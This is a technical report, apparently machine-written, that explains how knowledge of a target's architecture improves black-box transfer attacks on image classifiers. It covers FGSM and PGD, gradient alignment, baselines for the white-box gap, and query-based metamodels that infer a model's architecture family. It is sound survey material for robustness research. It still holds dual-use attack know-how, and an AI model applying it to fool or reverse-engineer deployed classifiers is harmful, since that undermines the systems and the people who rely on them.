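# How knowing a model's architecture makes black-box adversarial attacks cheaper

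## What the attacker can see, and how the white-box gap is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had fooled simple spam filters this way by 2004, and about a decade later they found that deep neural networks for recognising images were easy to fool too.

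In a white-box attack, the attacker has a full copy of the model and can compute the alteration to the input directly. An attacker who can reach the model only through a website or inside a device has to use a black-box attack, which uses neither the model's weights nor its gradients. A common kind is the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds a substitute, called the surrogate model, finds an input that fools it, and tries the same input on the real model, called the target model.

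The attack tends to work better the more the surrogate resembles the target. One similarity that helps is a shared architecture, meaning the types, sizes, order and connections of the network's layers. An attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. This attacker falls somewhere between a white-box attacker and one who has to guess the architecture, and measuring where takes some care.

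### Making an adversarial example

In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", although the two images look the same to a person. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints them.

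To find such a change, the attacker uses the training loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse on input x with correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, whereas the attacker keeps them fixed and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. These responses make up the input gradient, ∇ₓL. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient in one pass, but it requires both the architecture and the weights.

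The attacker also needs a limit, or the "small change" could turn the panda into a photograph of a gibbon. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε: no pixel value may move by more than ε from where it started. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change of at most ε per pixel would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and that the attack succeeds because many small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with image size even when ε stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values,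 so even at ε = 0.007 the output shifts by more than 1,000m.

Real networks bend, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack since Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

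Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The extra steps make the attack more effective against a network trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

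Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which the attacker wants any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer t, such as making the model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. This is usually much harder. FGSM adds the gradient-sign term, while the one-step targeted attack subtracts it to lower the loss for t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

### Levels of access

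NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, black-box attackers have little or none but may be able to query the model, and gray-box attackers fall in between. This report needs finer divisions within the gray-box category.

| What the attacker has | What surrogate this allows | NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | One with a guessed architecture | Black-box |
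| Architecture family, e.g. "some ResNet" | A relative of the target | Gray-box |
| Exact architecture | One with the target's layers and newly trained weights | Gray-box |
| Partial weights | One that starts from the recovered weights | Gray-box |
| Full weights | None needed | White-box |

The third row is one of NIST's own examples of a gray-box attack. The second and fourth count as gray-box only because they lie between the white-box and black-box extremes. NIST's general definition of white-box knowledge also includes the training data, but for adversarial examples NIST requires only the architecture and the parameters. That is reasonable because the input gradient depends on nothing else.

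The table lists partial weights after the architecture because attackers get them in that order. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that read a network's secrets from side channels, which are physical traces such as power use or radiation. Every attack on weights that it covers either assumed a known architecture or extracted it first. Some recovered only seven or eight bits of each 32-bit weight.

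Papers on transfer attacks use these labels loosely. Mądry and colleagues attacked their network with examples from an independently trained copy of the same network and called this a black-box attack. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained surrogates with the target's known architecture from scratch and called them "white-box surrogates". Both papers used same-architecture surrogates, which have the target's layers but different weights. So when Maia and colleagues write that their method "effectively turns a black-box into a white-box attack", they are comparing it with attacks from same-architecture surrogates, not with an attack computed on the target itself, which could well do better.

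NIST would call both of these gray-box. This report uses "black-box" more broadly, for any attack without the target's weights or gradients, so that an attacker who knows the architecture and one who guesses it can be compared on the same scale.

### The transfer attack, step by step

1. The attacker picks an architecture for the surrogate, by guesswork or from whatever information has leaked.
2. The attacker gathers training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) lists two options, the target's own training set or another set drawn from the same distribution. A third is to send inputs to the target and use its answers as labels.
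3. The attacker trains the surrogate. Training starts from random numbers, so even a surrogate with exactly the right architecture ends up with weights of its own.
4. The attacker runs a white-box attack such as FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, where every gradient is available.
5. The attacker submits the result to the target.

Step 4 does not involve the target. In the strict setting of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the target no queries while crafting the input. Other black-box attacks skip the surrogate and query the target, using its replies to search for an input that fools it. Transfer attacks are weakest at step 2. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists as a drawback that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's. Many experiments on architecture avoid this problem by training both models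 on the same public dataset.

Step 5 succeeds to the extent that a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's, which depends partly on how closely the two models' input gradients align. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

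An attacker who does not know the architecture can use an ensemble of surrogates, which is a set of models the attacker tries to fool jointly with one input, for example by following the gradient of their average loss. The attacker hopes that an input that fools several different models exploits a weakness they share, and that an unseen model shares it too. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested this against the Swin transformer, whose architecture is quite different from that of their convolutional surrogates. A momentum version of iterated FGSM fooled Swin 28.1% of the time with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, and 65.3% of the time with an ensemble of four convolutional networks.

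Targeted attacks transfer far less readily than untargeted ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2016) found that untargeted examples transferred well even between large models, but targeted examples rarely kept their chosen label unless the attack used an ensemble. Newer methods do better, but their results vary. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one targeted method succeeded on every image against its own surrogate, ResNet-50, but on only 6.2% against VGG-16, another convolutional network. The best method reached 80.5% on VGG-16. A result about architecture from untargeted attacks is therefore weak evidence about targeted ones.

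### The white-box gap

The attack success rate, S, is the share of crafted inputs that produce the error the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts. The white-box gap is the white-box success rate minus the black-box success rate on the same target with the same budget.

The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gives a real example. Seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself left it wrong on 50.0% of test images. The same attack computed on the independently trained copy left it wrong on 35.8%. The gap is 14.2 percentage points. (Both rates include images that the network got wrong without any attack.)

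To see what knowledge of the architecture contributes, one needs a third number, the success rate of an attacker without that knowledge. Call it S_base, and call the rates for the same-architecture surrogate and the white-box attack S_arch and S_white. Then

share of the gap closed = (S_arch − S_base) / (S_white − S_base)

In an invented example, a surrogate with a guessed architecture fools the target 40% of the time, a same-architecture surrogate 70%, and a white-box attack 100%. Knowing the architecture closes 30 points of the 60-point gap, so the share closed is one half. A share of 1 would mean that an attacker who knew the architecture gained nothing from also having the weights. The share is negative if the guessed architecture works better than the right one, and it is unstable when S_base is close to S_white, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

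All three rates should come from the same attack algorithm, because the choice of algorithm can greatly change the gap between them. Wang and colleagues report results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time but VGG-16 only 36.5%, while one-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6%. The extra steps had fitted the perturbation to the peculiarities of the surrogate. OPS, a recent method that applies many random transformations and perturbations while it computes the gradient, reached 98.8% on VGG-16 with the same surrogate and budget. An attacker with OPS had almost no gap left to close on that target, even without knowing its architecture. So a large benefit from knowing the architecture under FGSM or plain PGD may be much smaller for an attacker with better tools.

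### Three baselines

The remaining choice is how to define S_base. It can be the average over several wrong guesses, the best of them, or an ensemble.

Suppose that the 40% in the invented case was the average and that the best wrong guess scored 65%. With the same experiments, measuring from 65% means that the same-architecture surrogate closes 5 points out of 35, or about 14% of the gap rather than half.

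Something more drastic happens in the measurements of Maia and colleagues on CIFAR-10. When VGG-16 was the target, PGD on a same-architecture surrogate succeeded 74.29% of the time. The five wrong architectures scored as follows:

| Surrogate | Success against VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.64% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.60% |
| ResNet-101 | 83.04% |
| VGG-11 | 65.50% |
| AlexNet | 10.42% |

The wrong architectures have an average success rate of 66.24%, so the right one looks 8 points better. But it is 12 points worse than the best wrong guess, ResNet-18. If a white-box attack on VGG-16 always succeeded, knowing the architecture would close about 24% of the gap measured from the average, and minus 92% measured from ResNet-18. Without AlexNet, the average rises to about 80%, which is higher than the right architecture's rate.

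The average over wrong guesses assumes the attacker picks an architecture at random from a list, so it depends on which architectures are listed. Including a few very poor surrogates will make knowing the target's architecture look valuable. The best wrong guess understates that value because it assumes the attacker knows in advance which guess will work best. It is still worth reporting because an experienced attacker may have a fair idea of which architectures make good surrogates. An ensemble is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, as it needs no inside knowledge and is what a competent attacker would try anyway.

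The ensemble has to attack all its models jointly, though. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares reconstructed architectures with a baseline labelled "Ensemble". For a VGG target on CIFAR-10, the five single surrogates succeeded at rates of 0.26, 0.49, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.06, which average 0.314, and the ensemble figure is 0.31. The other columns match too. The baseline therefore appears to be an average of five separate attacks, one of them using the correct architecture, rather than one attack on all five models at once. Including the correct architecture raises the baseline a little, but averaging instead of attacking jointly probably lowers it by more, judging by the gain that Wang and colleagues saw against Swin.

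## Why attacks carry over between models of the same architecture

For small changes to the input, how well a transfer attack works depends on the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients. This angle might be smaller when the two models share an architecture, because their layers process the image in the same way. But models trained on the same data may also have similar gradients, whatever their architecture, so it is not obvious in advance how much a matching architecture helps.

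### The first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the relation as follows. Write g_s for the surrogate's input gradient and g_t for the target's. A small change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about δ · g_t, the first term of a Taylor expansion. Suppose the budget limits the overall length of the change, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attacker cannot compute g_t, so the best available step of length ε goes along g_s:

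δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖

The target's loss then rises by about

δ · g_t = ε ‖g_t‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along g_t itself and gains ε‖g_t‖. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of the white-box effect. This cosine is the gradient alignment.

For example, suppose the target changes its answer once its loss has risen by a certain amount, and a white-box attack needs ε = 2 to cause that rise. A transfer attack needs ε = 4 with an alignment of 0.5, and ε = 8 with an alignment of 0.25. If ε can be at most 5, the transfer attack fails at an alignment of 0.25 but succeeds if using the right architecture raises the alignment to 0.5.

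FGSM and PGD limit each pixel separately, so a similar ratio replaces the cosine. The step is ε · sign(g_s), which helps the attack at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign and hurts it elsewhere. If the signs agree on pixels that carry 60% of the target gradient's total absolute size and disagree on the rest, the transfer attack achieves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the white-box effect.

An attack can transfer even when the ratio is small. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that untargeted examples transferred well between models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even though the cosines between the models' gradients were close to 0. The panda needed a budget of at most 0.007, whereas many transfer experiments allow 16/255, about nine times as much. With the larger budget, a ratio of 0.11 would be enough, and the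 signs would have to agree on only about 56% of the target gradient. Even a cosine of 0.05 would be far above chance, because two random directions in the space of 224-by-224 colour images typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The approximation holds for small changes, or for larger ones if the loss is nearly linear. Otherwise the next term of the expansion matters. Its size is at most σε²/2, where σ is the largest curvature of the loss. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2023) includes this term in a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises as the gradients align and as the surrogate's loss gets smoother, but it uses the worst alignment over all the data, so it is more useful for identifying what helps transfer than for predicting success rates.

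The effect of curvature on the loss grows with the square of ε, so the linear estimate quickly gets worse as ε increases. In the example above, suppose that curvature could change the loss at ε = 2 by at most a tenth of the rise the attacker needs. At ε = 8, curvature could change the loss by up to 1.6 times that rise, enough to make the attack succeed at a much smaller ε or not at all. The estimate of 8 is therefore rough. PGD also recomputes the surrogate's gradient after every step, and the alignment at the original image may not hold at later steps.

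Transfer attacks sometimes beat white-box attacks, even though the first-order account implies they never can, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues saw this when they attacked models by corrupting their training data, and they note that earlier work had seen it with adversarial examples. A smoother surrogate can help the attack avoid a poor local optimum where a direct attack on the target gets stuck.

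In a small experiment, *FlyHack* (2026) found that alignment did not reliably predict transfer. It compared fifty networks modelled on the fruit fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size that differed only in their random seed had an average cosine of −0.076, which to first order rules out transfer, yet half of the attacks between them transferred under a fixed perturbation budget. The fly networks aligned better, with an average cosine of 0.137, and 61% of the attacks between them transferred. When each perturbation was only as large as its own source model required, the order reversed, with rates of 15% for the fly networks and 29% for the convolutional ones. The convolutional figures come from only 24 outcomes each, so the reversal may be noise.

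### Alignment, gradient size and variability

Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer:

- the gradient alignment
- the size of the target's gradient, ‖g_t‖, which makes a target easier or harder to fool whatever the surrogate
- the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at the attacked point changes when the surrogate learns from a different sample of the same kind of data

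The last one matters because an attack on an erratic surrogate may exploit a quirk of one training run.

The first test used models that told handwritten eights from nines. In each of ten repetitions, the researchers trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. The models were support vector machines, logistic classifiers, random forests and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, among others, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The better the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the error rate under a transfer attack came to the white-box rate, a statistically significant correlation. Simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. A second test, in which the attacker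 added up to 30 features to malicious Android apps to get them past a detector, confirmed the main findings.

These experiments compared learning algorithms, and their neural networks were tiny by current standards. They also do not show whether alignment causes transfer or merely accompanies it. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives more direct evidence from 16 pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks for reading digits. Training pushed eight pairs towards parallel gradients and eight towards perpendicular ones. Every network had the same architecture, but the median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that transfer also falls on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as gradients diverge. Alignment therefore affects transfer,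 and giving two models the same architecture does not guarantee that their gradients will align.

An attacker's choice of surrogate doesn't affect the size of the target's gradient. Knowing the architecture helps only through the alignment between the two models' gradients and the variability of the surrogate's loss, and a surrogate that improves one can worsen the other. If the target is a complex network with an erratic loss, a surrogate with the same architecture may align well with it but still be a poor model for finding perturbations. This might be why ResNet-18 was a better surrogate than VGG-16 for attacking a VGG-16 target in the experiment by Maia and colleagues, but that is a guess.

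### What the architecture fixes

The chain rule shows how an architecture gets into the input gradient. For a network of k layers,

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_kᵀ v

where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, and each J is a Jacobian, the table of how each output of a layer responds to each of its inputs. The architecture determines the shape of every Jacobian and which entries must be zero. The weights supply the numbers.

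A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image, so each pixel affects only nearby outputs. When the filters downsample by moving more than one pixel at a time, they cover some pixels more often than others, in a regular grid. In every ResNet-50, whatever its weights, the first filters are 7 by 7 pixels and move two pixels at a time. Away from the border, each pixel therefore falls under 16, 12 or 9 filter positions, depending on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even.

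A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and applies the same weights to each, so its first layer has a pattern that repeats with every patch. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, which changes the block's Jacobian from J to I + J. The I term passes the gradient back through the block unchanged.

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured which design choices affect transfer by attacking 69 ImageNet classifiers with one another's adversarial examples. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and attention. Depthwise convolution, a variant of ordinary convolution that needs less computation, made little difference.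 An attacker who learns only the basic type and the design of the first layer may therefore have much of the useful information.

Architectures also differ in their sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured this in versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They divided each version's sensitivity to low image frequencies (gradual changes) by its sensitivity to high ones (fine texture). The ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for a ResNet-50 and 0.57 for a ResNet-101. The transformer depended most on coarse structure, but the ratios for the two ResNets also differed by a factor of almost three.

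Some of the resemblance between models of the same architecture exists before training. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares which inputs different untrained networks place close together. In vision models, two random initialisations of one architecture shared on average 0.83 of this neighbourhood structure, compared with about 0.54 for models from different families. Training changes the structure drastically, so this early similarity may not last.

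### What the architecture leaves open

The same layers can hold very different weights. Sometimes this makes no difference. If two neurons in a layer trade places, along with their connections, the weights change but the network computes the same function. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a more general version. Let a network compute w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is its last set of weights. A second network can use the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the last weights Qᵀw, for any invertible matrix Q. Then

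(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The networks represent the input differently, but every attack on the input works equally well on both.

Real training runs produce functions that differ, but sometimes only slightly. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, and computed perturbations to push many images of one class into another. On the other networks, these perturbations succeeded about as often as on the networks used to compute them, or slightly less often. The test was fairly easy because the perturbations were allowed to be larger than usual. Changes to the networks' internal representations, rather than to the images, mostly failed to transfer.

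The surrogate's training method can greatly affect how well attacks transfer, even when both architectures stay the same. Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 surrogates and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With ordinary training of the surrogate, the attacks succeeded 79.9% of the time. Heavy use of CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another, cut this to 19.5%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss, raised it to 97.5%. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate also fooled a DenseNet-121 more often (93.0%) than the more closely related ResNet-50, though DenseNet-121 may simply be easier to fool. Adversarial training also changes a model's gradients, so an ordinary surrogate may be a poor match for a robust target with the same layers.

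Preprocessing is another unknown. If the target shrinks or compresses an image before classifying it, the relevant gradient is that of the whole pipeline. Even if the surrogate's network matches the target's exactly, a perturbation computed without the resizing step may rely on fine detail that is lost before the image reaches the target's first layer.

### Fragile features in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain this transfer in terms of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label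 on ordinary images, but a tiny perturbation can reverse its prediction.

Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so models learn fragile features along with robust ones. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

To show that such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. Every label now looked wrong to a person. New networks trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images from one class were given the same new class. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in normal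 images.

They then trained five architectures on a dataset of the second kind, made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary model of that architecture. Five architectures are too few to establish a firm trend, but the result is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared fragile features. It also suggests that architecture affects transfer, since some architectures learned the ResNet-50's features better than others.

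Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain every adversarial example. They cite examples that Nakkiran constructed to avoid exploiting fragile but predictive features. Those examples did not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between fragile and robust features, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns. That would change how to interpret the perturbations, but models could still share the patterns.

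### Architecture or data?

The two explanations are compatible. If models learn the same fragile features, their gradients will tend to align, and the first-order account applies as before. They disagree about where the alignment comes from, and in their pure forms they make different predictions:

| Surrogate and target | If only architecture mattered | If only shared features mattered |
|---|---|---|
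| Same architecture, separate samples of the same kind of data | High transfer | High transfer |
| Same architecture, different kinds of data | High transfer | Low transfer |
| Different architectures, same data | Low transfer | High transfer |

Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogate on different images from the target's. That experiment belongs in the top row and cannot settle the question, because both sets of digits contain the same features.

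Hwang and colleagues provide evidence on the bottom row. They used 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and counted how often each model's examples fooled the other, on images that both had classified correctly. Their published score is the logarithm of this percentage. Converted back, the typical rates between two models of one architecture are:

| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S (a vision transformer) |
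|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |

The typical transfer rate across all 69 architectures was 15%, even though all of them were trained on ImageNet, so shared training data is not enough for high transfer. A shared architecture is not enough either, since the rate for ResNet-50 dropped from 69% to 26%.

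A shared architecture probably makes attacks between ResNet-50s between two and five times as successful. Comparing 69% with 15% gives a factor of four or five, but the 69 models also differed in initialisation, settings and, to some extent, training regime. Measured from the 26% and 31% in the last row, the factor is closer to two. An attacker who knows the layers but not the training recipe should expect something near the lower end.

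The middle row of the predictions is harder to fill. CutMix changes the data that the surrogate sees, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also reduced gradient alignment, which they attribute to the shift in the data. This supports the shared-features explanation, but their surrogates and targets had different architectures. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on two different collections of images with the same classes.

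### Can representation similarity predict transfer?

If similar models are better surrogates, a similarity score might identify good surrogates without any attacks. A popular candidate is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed. One feeds the same images to two networks and records the activations of one layer from each in matrices X and Y, with the average of every column removed. In its simplest form, the score is

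CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. CKA can match corresponding layers across random seeds and even across architectures, which suggests that it captures something real about how networks work.

In theory, CKA might not predict transfer. Rotating a representation leaves CKA unchanged, but some other invertible transformations change it. In the construction by Gupta and colleagues, a suitable Q would therefore make the CKA between the two networks low, even though attacks on the input would still transfer perfectly.

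Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer better between similar networks. Across 20 convolutional networks, they found no attack for which similarity correlated consistently with transfer. They then trained a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no splits, on the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For attacks that do not use gradients, it predicted the transfer rate to within one percentage point in 74% of untargeted and 96% of targeted cases. For PGD and FGSM, which use gradients, its squared error was higher than that of always guessing the average rate, by 19% for untargeted attacks and 6% for targeted ones.

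Even the tree's successful predictions may have little to do with similarity. The number of layers nearly identifies a network, so the tree could have learned which targets are easy to fool. The rates it predicted best also varied little, by about three points around averages above 90%. Targeted PGD transferred more often than untargeted PGD in this study, 75% against 46%, which is the reverse of the usual result, so the success rates may not be comparable with those in other studies. The study also cannot show whether CKA would pick out the best of several surrogates with the same architecture, because all 20 architectures were different.

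Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose basing security tests on CKA. A developer would attack a new model from at least one surrogate with high CKA similarity to it, such as 0.55 or more, and one with low similarity, such as 0.35 or less. They do not test this proposal experimentally and rely on the results of Klause and Bunzel. Using varied surrogates is sensible anyway, but for PGD and FGSM those results give no reason to expect that choosing surrogates by CKA will work better than choosing them at random.

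## Guessing the architecture family from queries: Oh et al., 2018

To choose a surrogate that resembles the target, an attacker must learn about the target, most easily from its answers to queries. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017; presented at ICLR 2018) trained a second model to recognise a classifier's architecture family from its answers. This helped a transfer attack slightly, raising the target's error rate under attack from 82.2% to 85.7%.

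### A classifier of classifiers

Oh and colleagues call the second model a metamodel. Its input is the list of answers that a classifier f gives to n fixed images, and its output is a guess at the classifier's attributes:

m([f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)]) → attributes of f

To train the metamodel m, the attacker collects many classifiers with known attributes, sends the same n images to each, and adjusts m until it predicts the attributes from the outputs. The attacker then sends those images to the target and uses m to predict the target's attributes from its outputs.

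The researchers developed the method on classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because each takes about five minutes to train. They built 11,282 classifiers, varying 12 attributes. Eight concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of the convolutional filters, and four the optimiser and training data. A metamodel trained on 5,000 of these classifiers and tested on 1,000 others predicted the attributes correctly 73.4% of the time on average with 100 queries, against 34.9% by chance. It detected max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region, 94.9% of the time. It was less accurate on the number of convolutional layers, which it predicted correctly 67.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

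These figures are for a target that returns a probability for every digit. With only a ranking of the digits, average accuracy fell to 69.7%, and with only the top digit it fell to 39.5%, barely above chance. Nearly all good digit classifiers give the same top answer, so it reveals little about any one of them. With only the least likely digit, average accuracy was 54.4%.

The attacker can also design the query images. Oh and colleagues optimised a single image so that classifiers with max pooling would label it "1" and those without would label it "0". One query with that image, returning only the top label, detected max pooling 94.8% of the time. Combining designed images with a metamodel raised the average accuracy across all 12 attributes to 80.1%. But such images look nothing like normal inputs, so an operator might notice them.

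The metamodel also worked fairly well on targets unlike its training examples. When every target had more layers than any classifier used in training, the version that used ordinary images as queries kept 77% of its advantage over chance on the remaining attributes.

### Recognising the family of an ImageNet classifier

Training thousands of ImageNet classifiers would have cost too much, so Oh and colleagues used 19 public ones from five families:

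- two SqueezeNets, which are small convolutional networks with few weights
- four VGGs
- four VGGs with batch normalisation, an added step that rescales the values passing between layers
- five ResNets
- four DenseNets, which resemble ResNets but have many more skip connections

The metamodel predicted only a network's architecture family, using the network's outputs on ordinary photographs. In each of ten rounds, the researchers held out one network from every family, trained the metamodel on the other 14 and tested it on the five held out. They repeated this with ten random choices of query images. The metamodel was right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance.

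This is impressive with so few training examples, but the metamodel had only five families to choose from, and the training set included a similar network from the same family as each target. The metamodel would have given a target from a sixth family one of the five labels. It may also have relied partly on how the public networks were trained. In the digit experiments, a metamodel identified the optimiser 71.8% of the time and the portion of the training data 90.0% of the time, so a network's outputs reflect its training as well as its layers. A company's own ResNet, trained differently, might therefore be harder to recognise.

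### Attacks within and across families

The researchers used GAMAN, an untargeted attack that Oh, Fritz and Schiele had designed in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (2017) to hide people in photographs from recognition software. Each step raises the score of the most likely wrong label relative to the correct one, and that label may change between steps. The budget limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.

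To test attacks within a family, Oh and colleagues computed each perturbation jointly on all but one of the family's members and tried it on the one left out. For attacks on other families they also dropped one surrogate, to keep the numbers equal. The ensemble used one network from each of the five families. The table gives the percentage of 100 random ImageNet images that the target misclassified:

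| Surrogates | SqueezeNet target | VGG target | VGG with batch norm. target | ResNet target | DenseNet target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNets | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGGs | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGGs with batch norm. | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
| ResNets | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNets | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| Ensemble of all five families | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

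Each column of the table shows how well the different sources work against one target family. Against a ResNet, adversarial images generated using other ResNets caused errors 87% of the time, compared with 76% for DenseNets and 75% for the ensemble. Against a DenseNet, the rates were 90% for other DenseNets, 77% for ResNets and 80% for the ensemble. Against the two VGG families, where the ensemble already reached 93%, using the target's own family added only two or three points. Plain VGGs did slightly better against batch-normalised VGGs than other batch-normalised VGGs did.

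SqueezeNet is the exception, since attacks from its own family did no better than attacks from the ResNets and six points worse than attacks from the ensemble. The family has only two members, so leaving one out left a single surrogate. SqueezeNets were also poor surrogates in general. Their perturbations raised a DenseNet's error rate only from 29% to 35%.

### The share of the gap closed

The overall results, averaged over the families, were:

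| What the attacker attacks from | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| One network from each family | 82.2% |
| The predicted family | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 100% |

Predicting the family therefore closes (85.7 − 82.2) / (100 − 82.2) = 3.5 / 17.8 of the gap, or about 20%. Knowing the true family would close 4.0 / 17.8, or about 22%. The targets misclassified 31% of the images on average before any attack, so all four rates are higher than true attack success rates would be. This initial error doesn't affect the share of the gap closed, because it cancels out of both differences.

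The metamodel's mistakes lowered the attack's error rate by only half a percentage point. If it picked the wrong family about one time in ten, the attacks based on those wrong picks must still have caused errors on about 81% of images. Attacks based on a wrong family caused errors on only 61% on average, so the metamodel probably confused similar families. Confusing the two kinds of VGG, for example, would do little harm.

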